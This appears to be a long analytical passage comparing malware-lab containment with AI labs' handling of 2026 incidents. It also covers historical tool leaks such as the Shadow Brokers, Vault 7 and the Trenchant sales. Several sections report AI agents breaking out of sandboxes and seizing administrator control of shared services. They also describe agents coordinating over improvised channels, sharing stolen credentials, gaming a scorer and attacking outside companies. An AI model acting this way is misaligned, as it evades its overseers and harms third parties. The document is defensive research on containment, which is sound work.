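OpenAI also moved the family's checkpoints to restricted storage, removed the available copies from their original locations and began changing the encryption keys. Changing the keys locks out anyone who has only an old key, but it isn't cryptographic erasure, because OpenAI can still open the files with the new keys. It also doesn't affect copies that someone has already decrypted.

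A lab's inventory of its checkpoints may be incomplete. Chandramouli and Hibbard assume that an organisation knows where its sensitive data is, and warn that otherwise it will probably lose control of some of it. OpenAI was searching for these checkpoints during a company-wide emergency, and still took six days longer to find the last one, a little-used checkpoint it found on July 29. A lab that had never needed to search could easily have more undiscovered checkpoints.

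### What earlier runs left behind

To clean up its systems, OpenAI reinstalled the machines it knew were compromised, removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created, and began rebuilding the affected cluster and its storage.

On July 19, before this cleanup, agents running a different model found access material that earlier agents had left in the shared package service and used it to regain administrator control of the service. The separation between runs failed because there was no way to clear shared storage and cancel old credentials before each new run. Wiping the agents' own sandboxes would not have helped, because the material was outside them. DETER's plan avoided this problem by giving each experiment its own copies of the control servers and wiping those too.

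Some leftovers may have been in the prototype itself. Soon after OpenAI rebuilt the package service, agents found another way to leave messages there. OpenAI notes that it had trained them while the old message board was available. It also found that agents had learned to improvise such channels during training, and that training then reinforced the behaviour. A clean environment can't remove a habit that is already in the weights. Malware labs rarely face this problem, because running a stored sample doesn't change the stored copy.

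### Can a lab show that a model is gone?

It is hard for a lab to prove that no copy of a model exists. Researchers copy checkpoints to different machines for experiments, and searching for a checkpoint's hash would miss another checkpoint saved an hour later or a version compressed to run on cheaper hardware.

Cryptographic erasure would make deletion easier if the lab had prepared for it. The lab would encrypt each checkpoint with a separate key when saving it, and record every machine that received the key. To delete the checkpoint, the lab would stop the running copies and destroy the key. But if researchers had ever saved an unencrypted copy, it could remain usable after the lab believed the checkpoint was gone.

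Derived models also complicate deletion. Developers often train a new model from an existing checkpoint, or train one model on another's answers, which they call distillation. OpenAI mentions internal models that serve as "teachers" in this way. Deleting a teacher does not remove what its student learned. It is also unclear how closely related a model must be to count as derived. The model that reused the leftovers on July 19 was from the same family as Astra, which OpenAI later released, but its later training was different.

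The training data may also remain. With the same data and methods, a lab could train a similar model again, though probably not an identical one. If transcripts of a model's attacks end up in its successors' training data, the successors could learn the same behaviour. OpenAI says it is improving how it filters out AI-generated data that could have this effect. Kaspersky took a stricter form of the same precaution when it refused to write signatures from classified documents, which ruled out using the material at all.

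### Deleting the model or keeping the evidence

The best argument for deletion is that nobody can steal a deleted file. Only a few OpenAI employees used the prototype, so deleting it would do the company little commercial harm. Keeping it means guarding an unusually capable hacking model for as long as the file exists.

But investigators may need the model, because a transcript can't show what the model would have done if its target had refused permission. Anthropic changed its explanation of its incidents partly because of reruns that included an unreleased research model, which it could have deleted in July. The independent investigations that METR wants would also depend on the models still existing.

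Evidence in the test environment is also valuable, and wiping everything, as malware labs usually do, would destroy it. OpenAI saved the package service's storage before rebuilding the service in July. It also preserved the agents' files on the outside platform when it removed them from public view. Those files contained the Hugging Face credentials that linked the two companies' investigations. If OpenAI had deleted the files, it might have taken longer to learn who had been attacked.

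It seems better to keep a model that has caused a serious incident until outside investigators have finished with it. The lab needs only one or two encrypted copies, stored away from the research systems, and can delete the rest. It could destroy the keys to those copies on an agreed date unless an investigator or a court objected. Chandramouli and Hibbard advise organisations to check their legal duties to keep records before erasing anything.

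A lab should probably keep transcripts and network records longer than the weights. Anthropic took seven months to discover its January incident, and the public allegations against Kaspersky came three years after the upload. These records can contain victims' private data, which the lab should delete once the victims have been told and investigators no longer need it. The lab should record the date of each deletion, who ordered it and which copies it covered. Kaspersky could have answered several of its critics with a record like that.

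## How have malware and hacking tools leaked from labs?

Malware and hacking tools have leaked from labs by accident and through theft. In the two clearest accidents, people noticed the leak within a day. Thefts can stay hidden for much longer. One manager sold his company's hacking tools for about two and a half years before the company found out. Thefts have also done more damage, because the thief usually passes the tools to someone who wants to use them.

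### A worm left running overnight

The researchers who built some of the first worms lost control of one in their own building. *The "Worm" Programs* (Shoch and Hupp, 1982) describes experiments at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center, where worms used the spare capacity of a network of more than 100 computers, many of them idle at night. A worm looked for an idle machine, sent it a request to restart and gave it a copy of the program. If one machine dropped out, the others found a replacement.

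The researchers left a small worm running overnight as a test and found about 100 crashed machines around the building the next morning. They suspected that one copy of the worm had become corrupted. Each machine that loaded the bad copy crashed, which left the worm one machine short, so it tried to load onto another. Nobody could tell which machines were still running the worm, and some machines were in locked rooms.

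Shoch and Hupp had built the worms to stop on receiving a special message, and when they sent it over the network, all of them stopped. They had also left out the code for writing to disks, which probably saved their colleagues' files. But nothing limited a worm's growth while nobody was watching, so they later wrote a "worm watcher", a separate program that could shrink or stop a worm that grew too large.

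The stop message worked only because the worms were programmed to respond to it. Malware isn't, so analysts need a way to cut the infected machine's power or network connection from outside.

### Live samples released by mistake

ComboFix was a popular free program for removing malware. On January 29, 2013, its developer unintentionally distributed a virus with it. 404 Tech Support (2013) reported that the infected version was available for roughly nine hours. The virus, Sality, disables security software, inserts itself into other programs and copies itself onto removable drives, so anyone who ran ComboFix that day could have spread the virus.

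The developer of ComboFix, known as sUBs, handled large numbers of live samples every day. In an explanation copied to the MalwareTips forum thread *Eset: "Beware of Combofix - contains infected file"*, sUBs blamed a faulty mouse for an unwanted double click inside a zip archive of samples. That explains how the virus started, but not how it got into the published program. The missing control was probably a separate computer for preparing releases, one that never held samples.

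ESET's *Combofix* (2013) describes a program that was infected at its source. The antivirus company learned of the problem when its customers' antivirus software began flagging the downloads. The article repeats ESET's usual advice to download programs from their official websites, but that couldn't help in this case.

In a follow-up, ESET (2013) described how antivirus companies try to prevent such accidents. They keep malware on air-gapped networks, with cables and sockets in different colours so that nobody connects the wrong ones. They buy different brands of equipment for the malware network and the ordinary network, so that one fault is less likely to affect both. They change how files open on analysts' computers, which could have made a stray double click harmless. ESET thought staff habits mattered more than any of this equipment.

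Even a tool that never runs malware can spread it. G DATA's *Testing with live malware* (2026) describes a free program for detecting Shai-Hulud, a worm that steals developers' credentials and uses them to infect more software packages. The program came with test files that its author had apparently asked a language model to write. Comments in the files described them as simulations, but some actually deleted users' folders, and others sent data to criminals.

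The detector only read these files, so the danger was that a user would open one out of curiosity. G DATA found out when a customer sent in the files, thinking its antivirus program had flagged them by mistake. The author has since made them harmless. Nobody seems to have checked what the files did before publishing them, and G DATA points out that users didn't need them.

### Why are so few escapes on record?

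There are few confirmed public cases of a live sample escaping from an antivirus company's lab. ComboFix came from a small free project, not an antivirus company. Sophos describes how Coreflood infected the computer of an antivirus company's developer in February 2007, but that was an infection by criminals' malware, not the escape of a lab sample. Coreflood didn't spread to the rest of the company's network because the developer didn't have administrator rights on the network. Long afterward, the company's own product still didn't detect that version.

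Good practice probably explains part of why so few leaks are on record. Under DOS, the operating system that preceded Windows, an infected antivirus program could infect every file it scanned, so developers built tamper protection into their products. The malware has changed too. As ESET noted in 2013, most of it no longer copies itself, so a sample run by accident may damage only one computer.

But the record could also be short because leaks go unreported. Most samples are already circulating, so victims of an escaped copy would have no reason to suspect a lab. A company that sells protection from malware also has a reason to keep quiet about infecting someone. The ComboFix accident became public because outsiders downloaded the infected program and scanned it. If the virus had spread only to the developer's other computers, probably nobody else would have heard about it.

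Large escapes are harder to hide, especially if the sample is new, so their absence from the public record is some evidence that isolation works. Small ones could be fairly common without anyone outside the labs knowing. AI labs therefore shouldn't treat the short public record as a measure of how often malware labs' methods fail.

### A scanner that gave up its credentials

The security company whose scanner ran Claude Mythos 5's malicious PyPI package in 2026 made a basic mistake in handling live malware. A Python package can run code during installation, so installing an unknown one can run any malware it contains.

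According to Anthropic, the package's hidden code sent the scanner's credentials to a collection point Claude had set up. When automated scanners began installing the package, Claude took them for scripted actors in its exercise.

Anthropic believes the scanner trusted packages from PyPI, which would be odd for a program meant to find the unsafe ones. Two controls seem to have been missing. A machine that runs unknown code shouldn't hold credentials that work anywhere else or be able to send data to arbitrary addresses. The company could have put fake credentials on the scanner instead, so that any package that tried to use them would be detected.

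Anthropic discovered the break-in only when it searched its transcripts in July. By contrast, the member of the public who opened the AISI agent's code in an isolated environment exposed nothing outside it.

### The tools stolen from the NSA

On August 13, 2016, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers announced that it had stolen hacking tools from the Equation Group, which researchers link to the NSA. *The Shadow Brokers publishing the NSA vulnerabilities (2016)*, from the NATO-affiliated research centre CCDCOE, lists tools for attacking Cisco routers, Windows computers and Linux mail servers. The thieves had reportedly taken the material in 2013. The date the NSA noticed the theft isn't publicly known.

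The most damaging tool was EternalBlue, which exploited a flaw in Windows. The NSA had reportedly used it for five years without telling Microsoft about the flaw (IBTimes UK, *Did the NSA know it was hacked?*). Security experts cited by Fortune (2017) said the agency warned Microsoft after learning of the theft, a month before the tools appeared online. Microsoft released a fix on March 14, 2017, and the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue in April.

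The fix came too late for many users, or they didn't install it. *The Shadow Brokers*, an article on Kris Yotam's wiki, reports that tools from the April release infected more than 200,000 systems in the first two weeks. WannaCry used EternalBlue to spread in May, about two months after the fix. NotPetya, destructive malware disguised as ransomware, used the same exploit on June 27.

Other people could also improve the stolen tools. According to CCDCOE, for example, EXTRABACON worked only against older versions of Cisco's software until somebody adapted it to newer ones. A fix for the original tool may not protect against adapted versions.

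Nobody has publicly established how the Shadow Brokers got the tools, so it is hard to name the control that failed. They also may not have been the first outsiders to get some of the tools. The Hacker News' *Chinese Hackers Had Access to a U.S. Hacking Tool* (2021) reports evidence from the security company Check Point that other attackers had one of them more than two years before the Shadow Brokers appeared. A well-guarded archive wouldn't necessarily prevent this kind of leak, because the target may be able to record a tool when an agency uses it.

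### A year unnoticed at the CIA

The CIA's loss is better documented because the agency investigated itself and part of its report became public. The *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017) concludes that in spring 2016 an employee stole files from a network used to develop hacking tools. The agency didn't find out until March 7, 2017, when WikiLeaks announced that it had the material, which it called Vault 7. The task force wrote that if a foreign government had taken the files and kept them secret, "we might still be unaware of the loss".

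The task force called it the largest data loss in CIA history. It could only estimate the size as between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes because the network didn't record what users did. By October 2017, WikiLeaks had published detailed descriptions of 35 tools, along with user guides and a limited amount of source code.

Most of the missing controls were ordinary ones:

- Users shared administrator passwords.
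- The agency had no effective controls on removable drives.
- It had not separated most of its sensitive tools from one another, so a user could reach many of them.
- Old files stayed available to users indefinitely.

The network had nevertheless met all the agency's requirements at the time. The CIA protected its general office systems better than the specialised systems its teams ran for themselves, and no single official had the power to make sure all of them were secure. The hacking unit's managers had put building tools ahead of protecting them and had prepared nothing to limit the damage if the tools became public.

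The task force had moderate confidence that WikiLeaks didn't have the folder containing the final versions of all the tools. WikiLeaks had been publishing older versions from elsewhere on the network, which would be strange if it had the newer ones. The final versions were also better protected, and the folder was several terabytes, which made it harder to copy out.

### The manager who sold his company's exploits

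Trenchant, a division of the defence contractor L3Harris, makes hacking tools for the US government and its allies. It kept sensitive code on an air-gapped network, but one of its managers, Peter Williams, copied the code onto a portable drive at its offices in Washington and Sydney, then moved it to a personal computer. Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer Sentenced* gives the details from court records.

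Williams first contacted the buyer, a Russian broker called Operation Zero, in April 2022 under a false name. The contracts that followed promised more than $4 million in total, with extra payments if the tools kept working. Trenchant learned in October 2024 that a foreign broker had some of its software. It opened an inquiry and put Williams, who had become general manager that month, in charge of it.

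The inquiry found only one breach of the secure network, by a former employee who had connected an air-gapped device to the internet. In February 2025, Williams suspended another employee, whom the company later fired. A colleague reportedly told that employee that the company suspected him of leaking exploits, and he denies doing so. Williams meanwhile kept selling exploits, and in June 2025 he signed a $500,000 contract with the broker and delivered the code, days before meeting the FBI to discuss the theft. He confessed after agents confronted him with evidence.

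According to the US Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*, Williams pleaded guilty on October 29, 2025 to stealing trade secrets and admitted taking eight components and costing the company $35 million. A judge sentenced him in February 2026. The harm to other people is harder to measure, but US officials say Operation Zero resold some of the tools to at least one unauthorised user.

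The air gap kept outsiders out but didn't stop an insider who was allowed to use the network. Trenchant needed a control on copying to drives, such as requiring two people to approve each copy and setting off an alarm for any unapproved one. It also needed an investigator who didn't report to anyone with access. Without one, Williams was able to continue for roughly eight more months.

### Where an exploit kit went next

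A hacking tool made for a few careful customers can end up with people who use it on anyone. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) traces an iPhone exploit kit through three users in 2025. In February, a surveillance company's customer was using parts of it in highly targeted operations. That summer, suspected Russian spies put it on hacked Ukrainian websites, where it attacked selected visitors from one area. By the end of the year, criminals operating from China had it on fake financial websites, where they attacked visitors regardless of location and stole cryptocurrency.

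The kit contained 23 exploits, but none worked against the latest iPhone software, so people who had updated were safe from it. Prompt updates were again more important than knowing who had the tool.

Google couldn't tell how the kit got from one group to the next. Schneier on Security's *Possible US Government iPhone Hacking Tool Leaked* (2026) quotes a TechCrunch report in which two former L3Harris employees said that Trenchant had developed at least part of the kit. This has led to speculation that Williams sold it. The timing fits, but the claim rests on anonymous sources, and the published court records don't identify the kit as one of the stolen tools.

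### FireEye's countermeasures

FireEye, a security company, handled a theft much better. In December 2020, it announced that a state-sponsored attacker had stolen the tools it used to imitate attackers when testing customers' defences (FireEye, 2020). It didn't say how the attacker got in or how long the theft went unnoticed, so it's unclear from the announcement which control was missing.

FireEye didn't know whether the thieves would use the tools or publish them. With the announcement, it released hundreds of countermeasures for detecting the tools, including YARA rules, and listed the known flaws that people should fix to make the tools less effective. It had added the detection rules to its own products and shared them with the US government.

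When FireEye announced the theft, it had not seen anyone use the stolen tools. It was too early to judge whether the countermeasures worked, but the approach seems sound. Publishing the detection rules made the tools less useful for FireEye's own tests, since customers' software would now recognise them, but it gave the thieves very little.

FireEye also had an easier problem than the NSA, because its tools used only known flaws and documented methods, and many of the tools were already public. When the NSA lost EternalBlue, the flaw it exploited had no fix, so Microsoft had to write one.

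### Who could copy a model's weights?

Stealing a model's weights requires access to a system that stores them, or to a person or program with that access. Outside testers don't normally hold the weights, so the people best placed to steal them are employees and anyone who takes over an employee's account. Sharing the weights gives many more people the chance to leak them. In 2023, Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them, and about a week later somebody posted them online for anyone to download.

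In August 2026, Anthropic described a company-wide security effort it had begun in April. Its exposure was growing faster than its defences, and it had judged Mythos capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers. It temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. It also reduced the number of people and automated accounts with standing access (permission that stays in place all the time, rather than for one job) to systems containing weights or customer data.

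Anthropic also set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default and got better at spotting unexpected behaviour on its machines, a kind of monitoring the CIA's network had badly lacked. These precautions are not evidence that anyone has tried to steal Claude. The account omits how many people still have access and what would happen if one of them brought in a portable drive.

Two terabytes of model weights would be slow to send over a restricted line, as the CIA's folder of final tools would have been, but they would fit on a single portable drive. The CIA employee may have taken as much as 34 terabytes. A lab that limits network traffic therefore also has to control its drives and who is allowed to carry them. It would be safer still if nobody, including senior managers, could copy a complete set of weights on their own.

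Automated accounts deserve the same attention as human ones. Anthropic says it now has to defend against its own models hacking out of its systems, and against attackers using Claude or other models to break in. In an early example from July, agents in OpenAI's research systems read stored passwords and keys. An agent with legitimate access to model weights could also become an insider threat without being bribed, by copying the weights to help complete its task.

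The versions used for testing need particular care because a stolen helpful-only model would have no refusal training to remove, which would make it more useful to a criminal than the commercial version. Few employees need such a model, so access should be easier to restrict. But labs may overlook test systems, as the CIA overlooked its development network, because a specialised team runs them outside the company's main controls. Anthropic admits that its security effort in the spring missed evaluations, above all those run by outside companies. No weights leaked in that case, but a similar oversight could expose a helpful-only model to theft.

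### Would countermeasures help after a model is stolen?

If somebody stole a model, its developer could try publishing detection rules, as FireEye did, but they would be much less useful. FireEye's tools were fixed programs that victims' computers could recognise, whereas a stolen model would run on the thief's hardware and could write different code for each attack. Publishing a hash of the weights would achieve little, because the thief could keep the file off any website or cloud service that checked for it.

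FireEye's list of flaws to fix is more promising. The developer would still have its own copy of the model and could use it to search widely used software for flaws, then report them to the companies that could fix them. The thief's copy would probably find some of the same flaws, but it would also find others, because a model's results vary from run to run and the thief would choose different targets. Fixes would also take time to write and longer to reach everyone. WannaCry infected computers that had not installed an existing fix.

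The developer might learn of the theft too late. The CIA learned of its loss from WikiLeaks, and Trenchant learned of its loss after its tools had reached a broker. Someone who stole a model for private use would have no reason to announce the theft. The developer should therefore start looking for flaws as soon as it finds that a model is good at exploiting them. Doing so would also make the stolen copy less valuable, much as Williams' buyer paid less if an exploit stopped working.

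Once the developer discovers a theft, it should probably announce it quickly. The NSA had some reason to tell only Microsoft at first, because publicising an unfixed flaw helps attackers find it. News of a stolen model doesn't help attackers in the same way. It might attract buyers, but it would also let defenders look for unusual attacks and cloud companies watch for the weights. The announcement could include the results of tests with safeguards off, so that people know what the stolen model can do.

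None of this would help much with harms that don't depend on software flaws. A helpful-only model could also run influence campaigns or help with biological weapons, and no software company can release a fix for those.

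## Where does the comparison with malware break down?

Following earlier malware labs, Kreibich and colleagues assumed that malware could do anything inside its virtual machine but could not break out. Their lab, GQ, depended on this assumption because the computers that hosted its virtual machines were also connected to the network that staff used to manage the lab. A sample that reached a host might have got around the containment rules.

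Malware labs could reasonably assume that most samples would not escape, because a sample can escape only if its author knew of a suitable flaw and wrote code to exploit it. Few criminals would waste such a valuable flaw on a spambot. A model can study the machine it is using and look for a flaw there, so it doesn't need an exploit written in advance.

### Breaking out of the sandbox

*VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (Dinaburg, 2026) describes an experiment in which Dinaburg, who works for the security company Trail of Bits, told OpenAI's GPT 5.6-Cyber to break out of an ordinary virtual machine. Dinaburg counted three escapes. The first relied on a flaw that was already public. After Dinaburg updated the host, the model got out through flaws whose fixes hadn't reached that version of Linux. Dinaburg then installed the latest virtualisation software, and the model escaped by combining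 three previously unknown flaws with one that already had a fix.

The first escape is debatable, because the model crashed the host instead of getting out cleanly. Dinaburg was also using an old version of Linux with some processor protections switched off. The third escape is harder to dismiss, because the model worked for about 12 hours with very little help. Dinaburg mostly restarted the computer when it froze.

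The same model failed to escape from Firecracker, a stripped-down virtual machine built for security, according to the security newsletter tl;dr sec (*VMs won't contain Cyber-capable Agents, AWS AI Security Analyst, Decompilers vs LLMs*). This is only one model and one product, but the result suggests that the features of an ordinary virtual machine, such as a simulated display, are a large part of the problem. Dinaburg also recommends giving agents as little access as possible, monitoring them, limiting their time and starting each run in a fresh environment.

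Containers, which share their host's operating system, are weaker still. In *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape*, Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues (2026) planted a known weakness in each of 18 container setups and placed each container inside a virtual machine for safety. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, escaped in 56% of runs. Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, escaped from every setup at least once in five tries.

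Those two figures somewhat overstate the improvement, because one is a success rate while the other counts any success in five tries, and Mythos Preview could use 40 times as much text per run. But Opus 4.5 had never solved the harder setups, so much of the gain is probably real. The test doesn't show how often models would escape from a well-configured container, since every setup had a weakness.

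In all 14 of Mythos Preview's failed runs, the sandbox stopped responding, typically because the model crashed it during an attack. A lab should therefore treat a crashed sandbox as a possible escape attempt. OpenAI's staff did not discover that agents had taken over the package service until the service crashed in July.

A model that leaves its sandbox still has to get through the network around it. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. Both Astra models took control of it in every completed run, without human help. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the Hugging Face attack, failed every time. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

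The conditions favoured the models. Nobody was defending the network, AISI had turned off some of Windows' protections, and a misconfigured router gave the models easier access than intended. A lab that watches its research network closely should be harder to attack. But the router mistake got through even though AISI had built the network with a specialist company and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre had helped review its design. Similarly, models found four ways around the weaknesses that Marchand and colleagues had planted, two of them through default login details the team had left on the outer virtual machine.

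Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* is more reassuring because it found no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. The two results may be compatible, since a network without defenders isn't fully hardened. But Irregular's result should reassure a lab only if the lab's sandboxes are as secure as those targets, and the sandboxes in the 2026 incidents were less secure.

There isn't much other evidence. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, lists only six papers that test whether agents can break out of their environment or subvert its limits. For now, a lab should assume that a leading model may escape from an ordinary virtual machine, and make sure controls outside the machine can still stop it.

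### Runs that help one another

GQ put each infected machine on its own virtual network, and machines could exchange traffic only if the rules allowed it. An analyst could reset one without affecting the others. OpenAI's agents also had separate sandboxes, but they could reach one another through the message board in the package service. METR and Redwood Research found that within four hours, agents on the board had developed a way to cheat on any ExploitGym task, and that they then spent days working together on how to get the scorer to accept it.

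Agents also used the board to share credentials and attack methods. On July 10, one agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials and posted them for the others. When another agent got Hugging Face's systems to disclose private files, agents in separate runs repeated the attack.

Agents can also share information through websites outside the lab. AISI reports that one of its agents left public messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. The agent included instructions for reusing the accounts and files it had created, and later agents found and used them. Resetting AISI's virtual machines would not have removed anything from GitHub.

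Rare escapes could do far more damage when each run can use what earlier runs found. Suppose each of 1,000 runs has a one in 1,000 chance of finding a way out. If the runs can't communicate, an average of one will find it. If they take place one after another, and each can read and use what earlier runs left behind, an average of about 370 will have a way out. The chance that at least one run finds a way out is about 63% in both cases.

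Malware bots also cooperate, but usually through a channel their author wrote into the program, which an analyst can look for and block. OpenAI's agents improvised their own channels. OpenAI thinks this habit came from training with an official collaboration tool, through which models learned that working together was useful. During one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level, but the more serious kind, such as passing on data, rose sharply.

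Anthropic found no attempt to coordinate in its four incidents, each of which involved agents working alone. The agents may have had no way to contact one another, so this doesn't show that they wouldn't coordinate if they could. If agents might be in contact, staff who see one misbehave should pause every run that could have read its messages, including any that look normal.

### The task can supply the motive

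Malware has a purpose chosen by its author, whereas a model being tested gets its purpose largely from the tester. A tester who sets an impossible task can push the model towards trying to escape the sandbox.

On OpenAI's message board, 93% of the tasks discussed were among the 198 in ExploitGym that no model had solved. If OpenAI counted each task only once, no more than about 15 of the other 700 were discussed there. The agents rarely gave up on a task. They were more likely to join the board and the attacks on Hugging Face the harder the task was and the more reasoning they did.

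Testers can't just delete the impossible tasks, because they don't know which ones those are. *ExploitGym* (2026), the paper that introduced the test, warned that some of the software flaws in it might not be exploitable. The researchers didn't have a working solution for every task, partly because such solutions are hard to write. That also made it less likely that models had seen the answers in training. In the researchers' own experiments, no model solved more than 157 tasks within two hours, and all the models together solved 239. A tester who had then dropped every unsolved task would have lost about 460 that OpenAI's models later solved.

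Limiting the length of runs would help, but it would also affect the results. Marchand and colleagues found that models escaped more often when they could use more text, so a sandbox that holds in a short trial may not hold in a long evaluation. Long runs seem to make a model both more able to escape and more likely to try. Testers who need long runs to measure a model's full ability should save their strongest isolation for them.

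Impossible tasks explain only some of the misconduct. Faulty prompts contributed to it at the UK's AISI, but the institute also saw misconduct in runs where the agent had everything it needed to solve the task properly.

If a bad task is used in training, its effects can outlast the run. In one of OpenAI's training tasks, an agent had to set a social media post's update time to a specific value, but the website had no way to do this. The agent took administrator control of its machine and changed the time anyway, and the training process rewarded it. OpenAI found that this kind of unauthorised probing became more common during one of the training runs for the prototype that led the Hugging Face attack.

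### Can good behaviour count as a layer of defence?

Since training can make a model behave worse, it should also be able to make one behave better. A malware lab cannot improve its worms in this way, because a worm edited to be harmless is no longer the one the lab wanted to study. Anthropic therefore treats good behaviour as one of several layers of defence and writes that "Claude should behave appropriately when other layers fail." AISI takes a stricter view of sandboxes: "good containment should not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries."

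These statements conflict less than they seem to. Anthropic describes a goal for training, while AISI describes how to build a sandbox in case training has failed. Anthropic also accepts that proper isolation would have prevented its incidents. The two positions would conflict only if a lab used a model's good record to justify weaker containment. AISI had come close to this in July, when it gave agents open internet access and saw no need to tell models with alignment training how to use it. That experience supports its stricter rule.

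A model's good behaviour can still greatly reduce the risk. In preliminary experiments after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI found that models could be more than 100 times less likely to attack systems outside the test when given the system prompt and surrounding software that its customers get. Testers could probably keep that prompt's instructions to stay within bounds without making the model worse at attacking permitted targets. OpenAI now also runs an alignment evaluation that can block a model from internal use.

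Even a hundredfold reduction may not be enough in a large test. If a better prompt had cut the roughly 700 agents in the Hugging Face attack to seven, those seven might still have found the exposed credentials. In the actual attack, a single agent posted them for everybody.

The two layers may fail together. At Irregular, the open connection also made Claude's prompt false, which helped the model explain away signs that its targets were real. Because one mistake weakened both layers, a lab can't treat them as independent and multiply their failure rates.

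### What follows for helpful-only models?

A helpful-only model may have lost some restraint towards outsiders along with its refusals. The published incidents don't settle this, because in the best-documented cases the models still had their safety training. A lab should therefore not rely on a helpful-only model to behave well, and should follow AISI's rule strictly.

There is a little indirect evidence that removing refusals has side effects. tl;dr sec summarises an informal test by John McIntosh, in which open models with weights edited to remove refusals judged whether suspected software flaws were real. The most heavily edited model accepted 96% of the candidates, compared with 65% for the original, and never found the real flaw. It sometimes explained correctly why a finding was wrong and then confirmed it anyway.

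Editing weights this way differs from training a helpful-only model, so the result may not carry over. But it suggests that a model that has become worse at saying no might also be worse at concluding that a target is off limits, even after noticing the evidence.

Testing the ordinary version first may also give a lab false confidence in its sandbox. In the experiments by Marchand and colleagues, GPT-5.2 escaped in 27% of runs, compared with 50% for the older GPT-5. GPT-5.2 used refusal language in about 46% of its runs and stopped early in 92% of its failures. The researchers suspect that changes in training had made it a less capable agent, but some of the gap may have come from refusals. A helpful-only version might not refuse, so the lab should test the sandbox against the version it plans to run.

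Many hacking tests don't need a helpful-only model, since Mythos 5.1 did very well on Anthropic's Firefox test with its refusal training intact. The tests that need one, such as some in biology, can often run without a live network, which makes strict isolation much easier.

### Would ordinary security have been enough?

McKerchar argues in *When AI doesn't know the target is real* that familiar security measures still determine whether an attack succeeds. McKerchar writes for Sophos, a security company with an interest in that conclusion, but Anthropic's July report supports it. Anthropic's models got into real systems through weaknesses such as poor passwords and pages that required no login. Measures that keep out a human attacker who relies on those weaknesses would also keep out a model.

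The argument applies to the labs as well as to their victims, since closing or limiting the internet connection would probably have prevented the incidents at Irregular and AISI. OpenAI's agents used previously unknown flaws, but these got them online only because the package service had an internet connection. On July 19, agents also used a recently published flaw to take over a machine in OpenAI's research systems, and faster updates might have prevented the takeover.

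Most of the 2026 incidents happened because the labs testing AI models had not applied malware labs' methods, so they give little reason to think those methods are obsolete. This is less reassuring about future models. An agent has no need to attack the hypervisor when a simpler way out is open, so incidents like those at Irregular reveal little about how well a stronger barrier would hold. As labs close the simple routes, more of the remaining escapes will probably involve flaws that nobody knew about.

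Dinaburg's experiment supports both sides. An ordinary virtual machine failed even with the latest software. The simpler one held, and removing unnecessary features is standard security advice. The principles may stay the same while applying them becomes harder. Fixes reached Dinaburg's version of Linux too slowly to stop a model that could find them and work out which flaws they repaired. OpenAI says that the fundamentals matter as much as ever, but that no single control should count as fully reliable. McKerchar sees some value in well-behaved models as an extra layer of defense.

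### Pathogens, intruders and insiders

Biosafety practice can also help AI labs decide on precautions. Biologists assess the procedure as well as the organism, so a pathogen may need stricter precautions in work that sprays droplets into the air. An AI lab could likewise require stronger isolation for a long hacking test than for a written biology quiz, even with the same model. Biologists also use a weakened strain if it will answer the question, and AI testers can similarly choose a model with its safety training intact. But biosafety has little to offer against a model that might deliberately search for a way out, because pathogens don't do that.

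Dinaburg compares agents to an "advanced persistent threat", the security industry's term for skilled and patient attackers, often working for a government. The comparison describes agents' abilities well, but such attackers usually have to break in first. Testers give an agent a working computer and permission to run commands on it.

In that respect, an agent is more like an employee who might misuse legitimate access. Companies that guard against insiders give each person only the access the job requires, watch for unusual behaviour and plant decoys, such as fake passwords that set off an alarm when someone tries them. OpenAI is adding such decoys to its research systems. Companies also assume that insiders may work together or alter records, as OpenAI's agents did.

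Some protections against insiders work less well on models. Background checks and the threat of prosecution have no obvious equivalent. Requiring two people to approve a risky action works because the second person may object, but a second copy of the same model may make the same mistake or go along with the first. The second approval should come from a person, or at least from a different model that can't exchange messages with the first.
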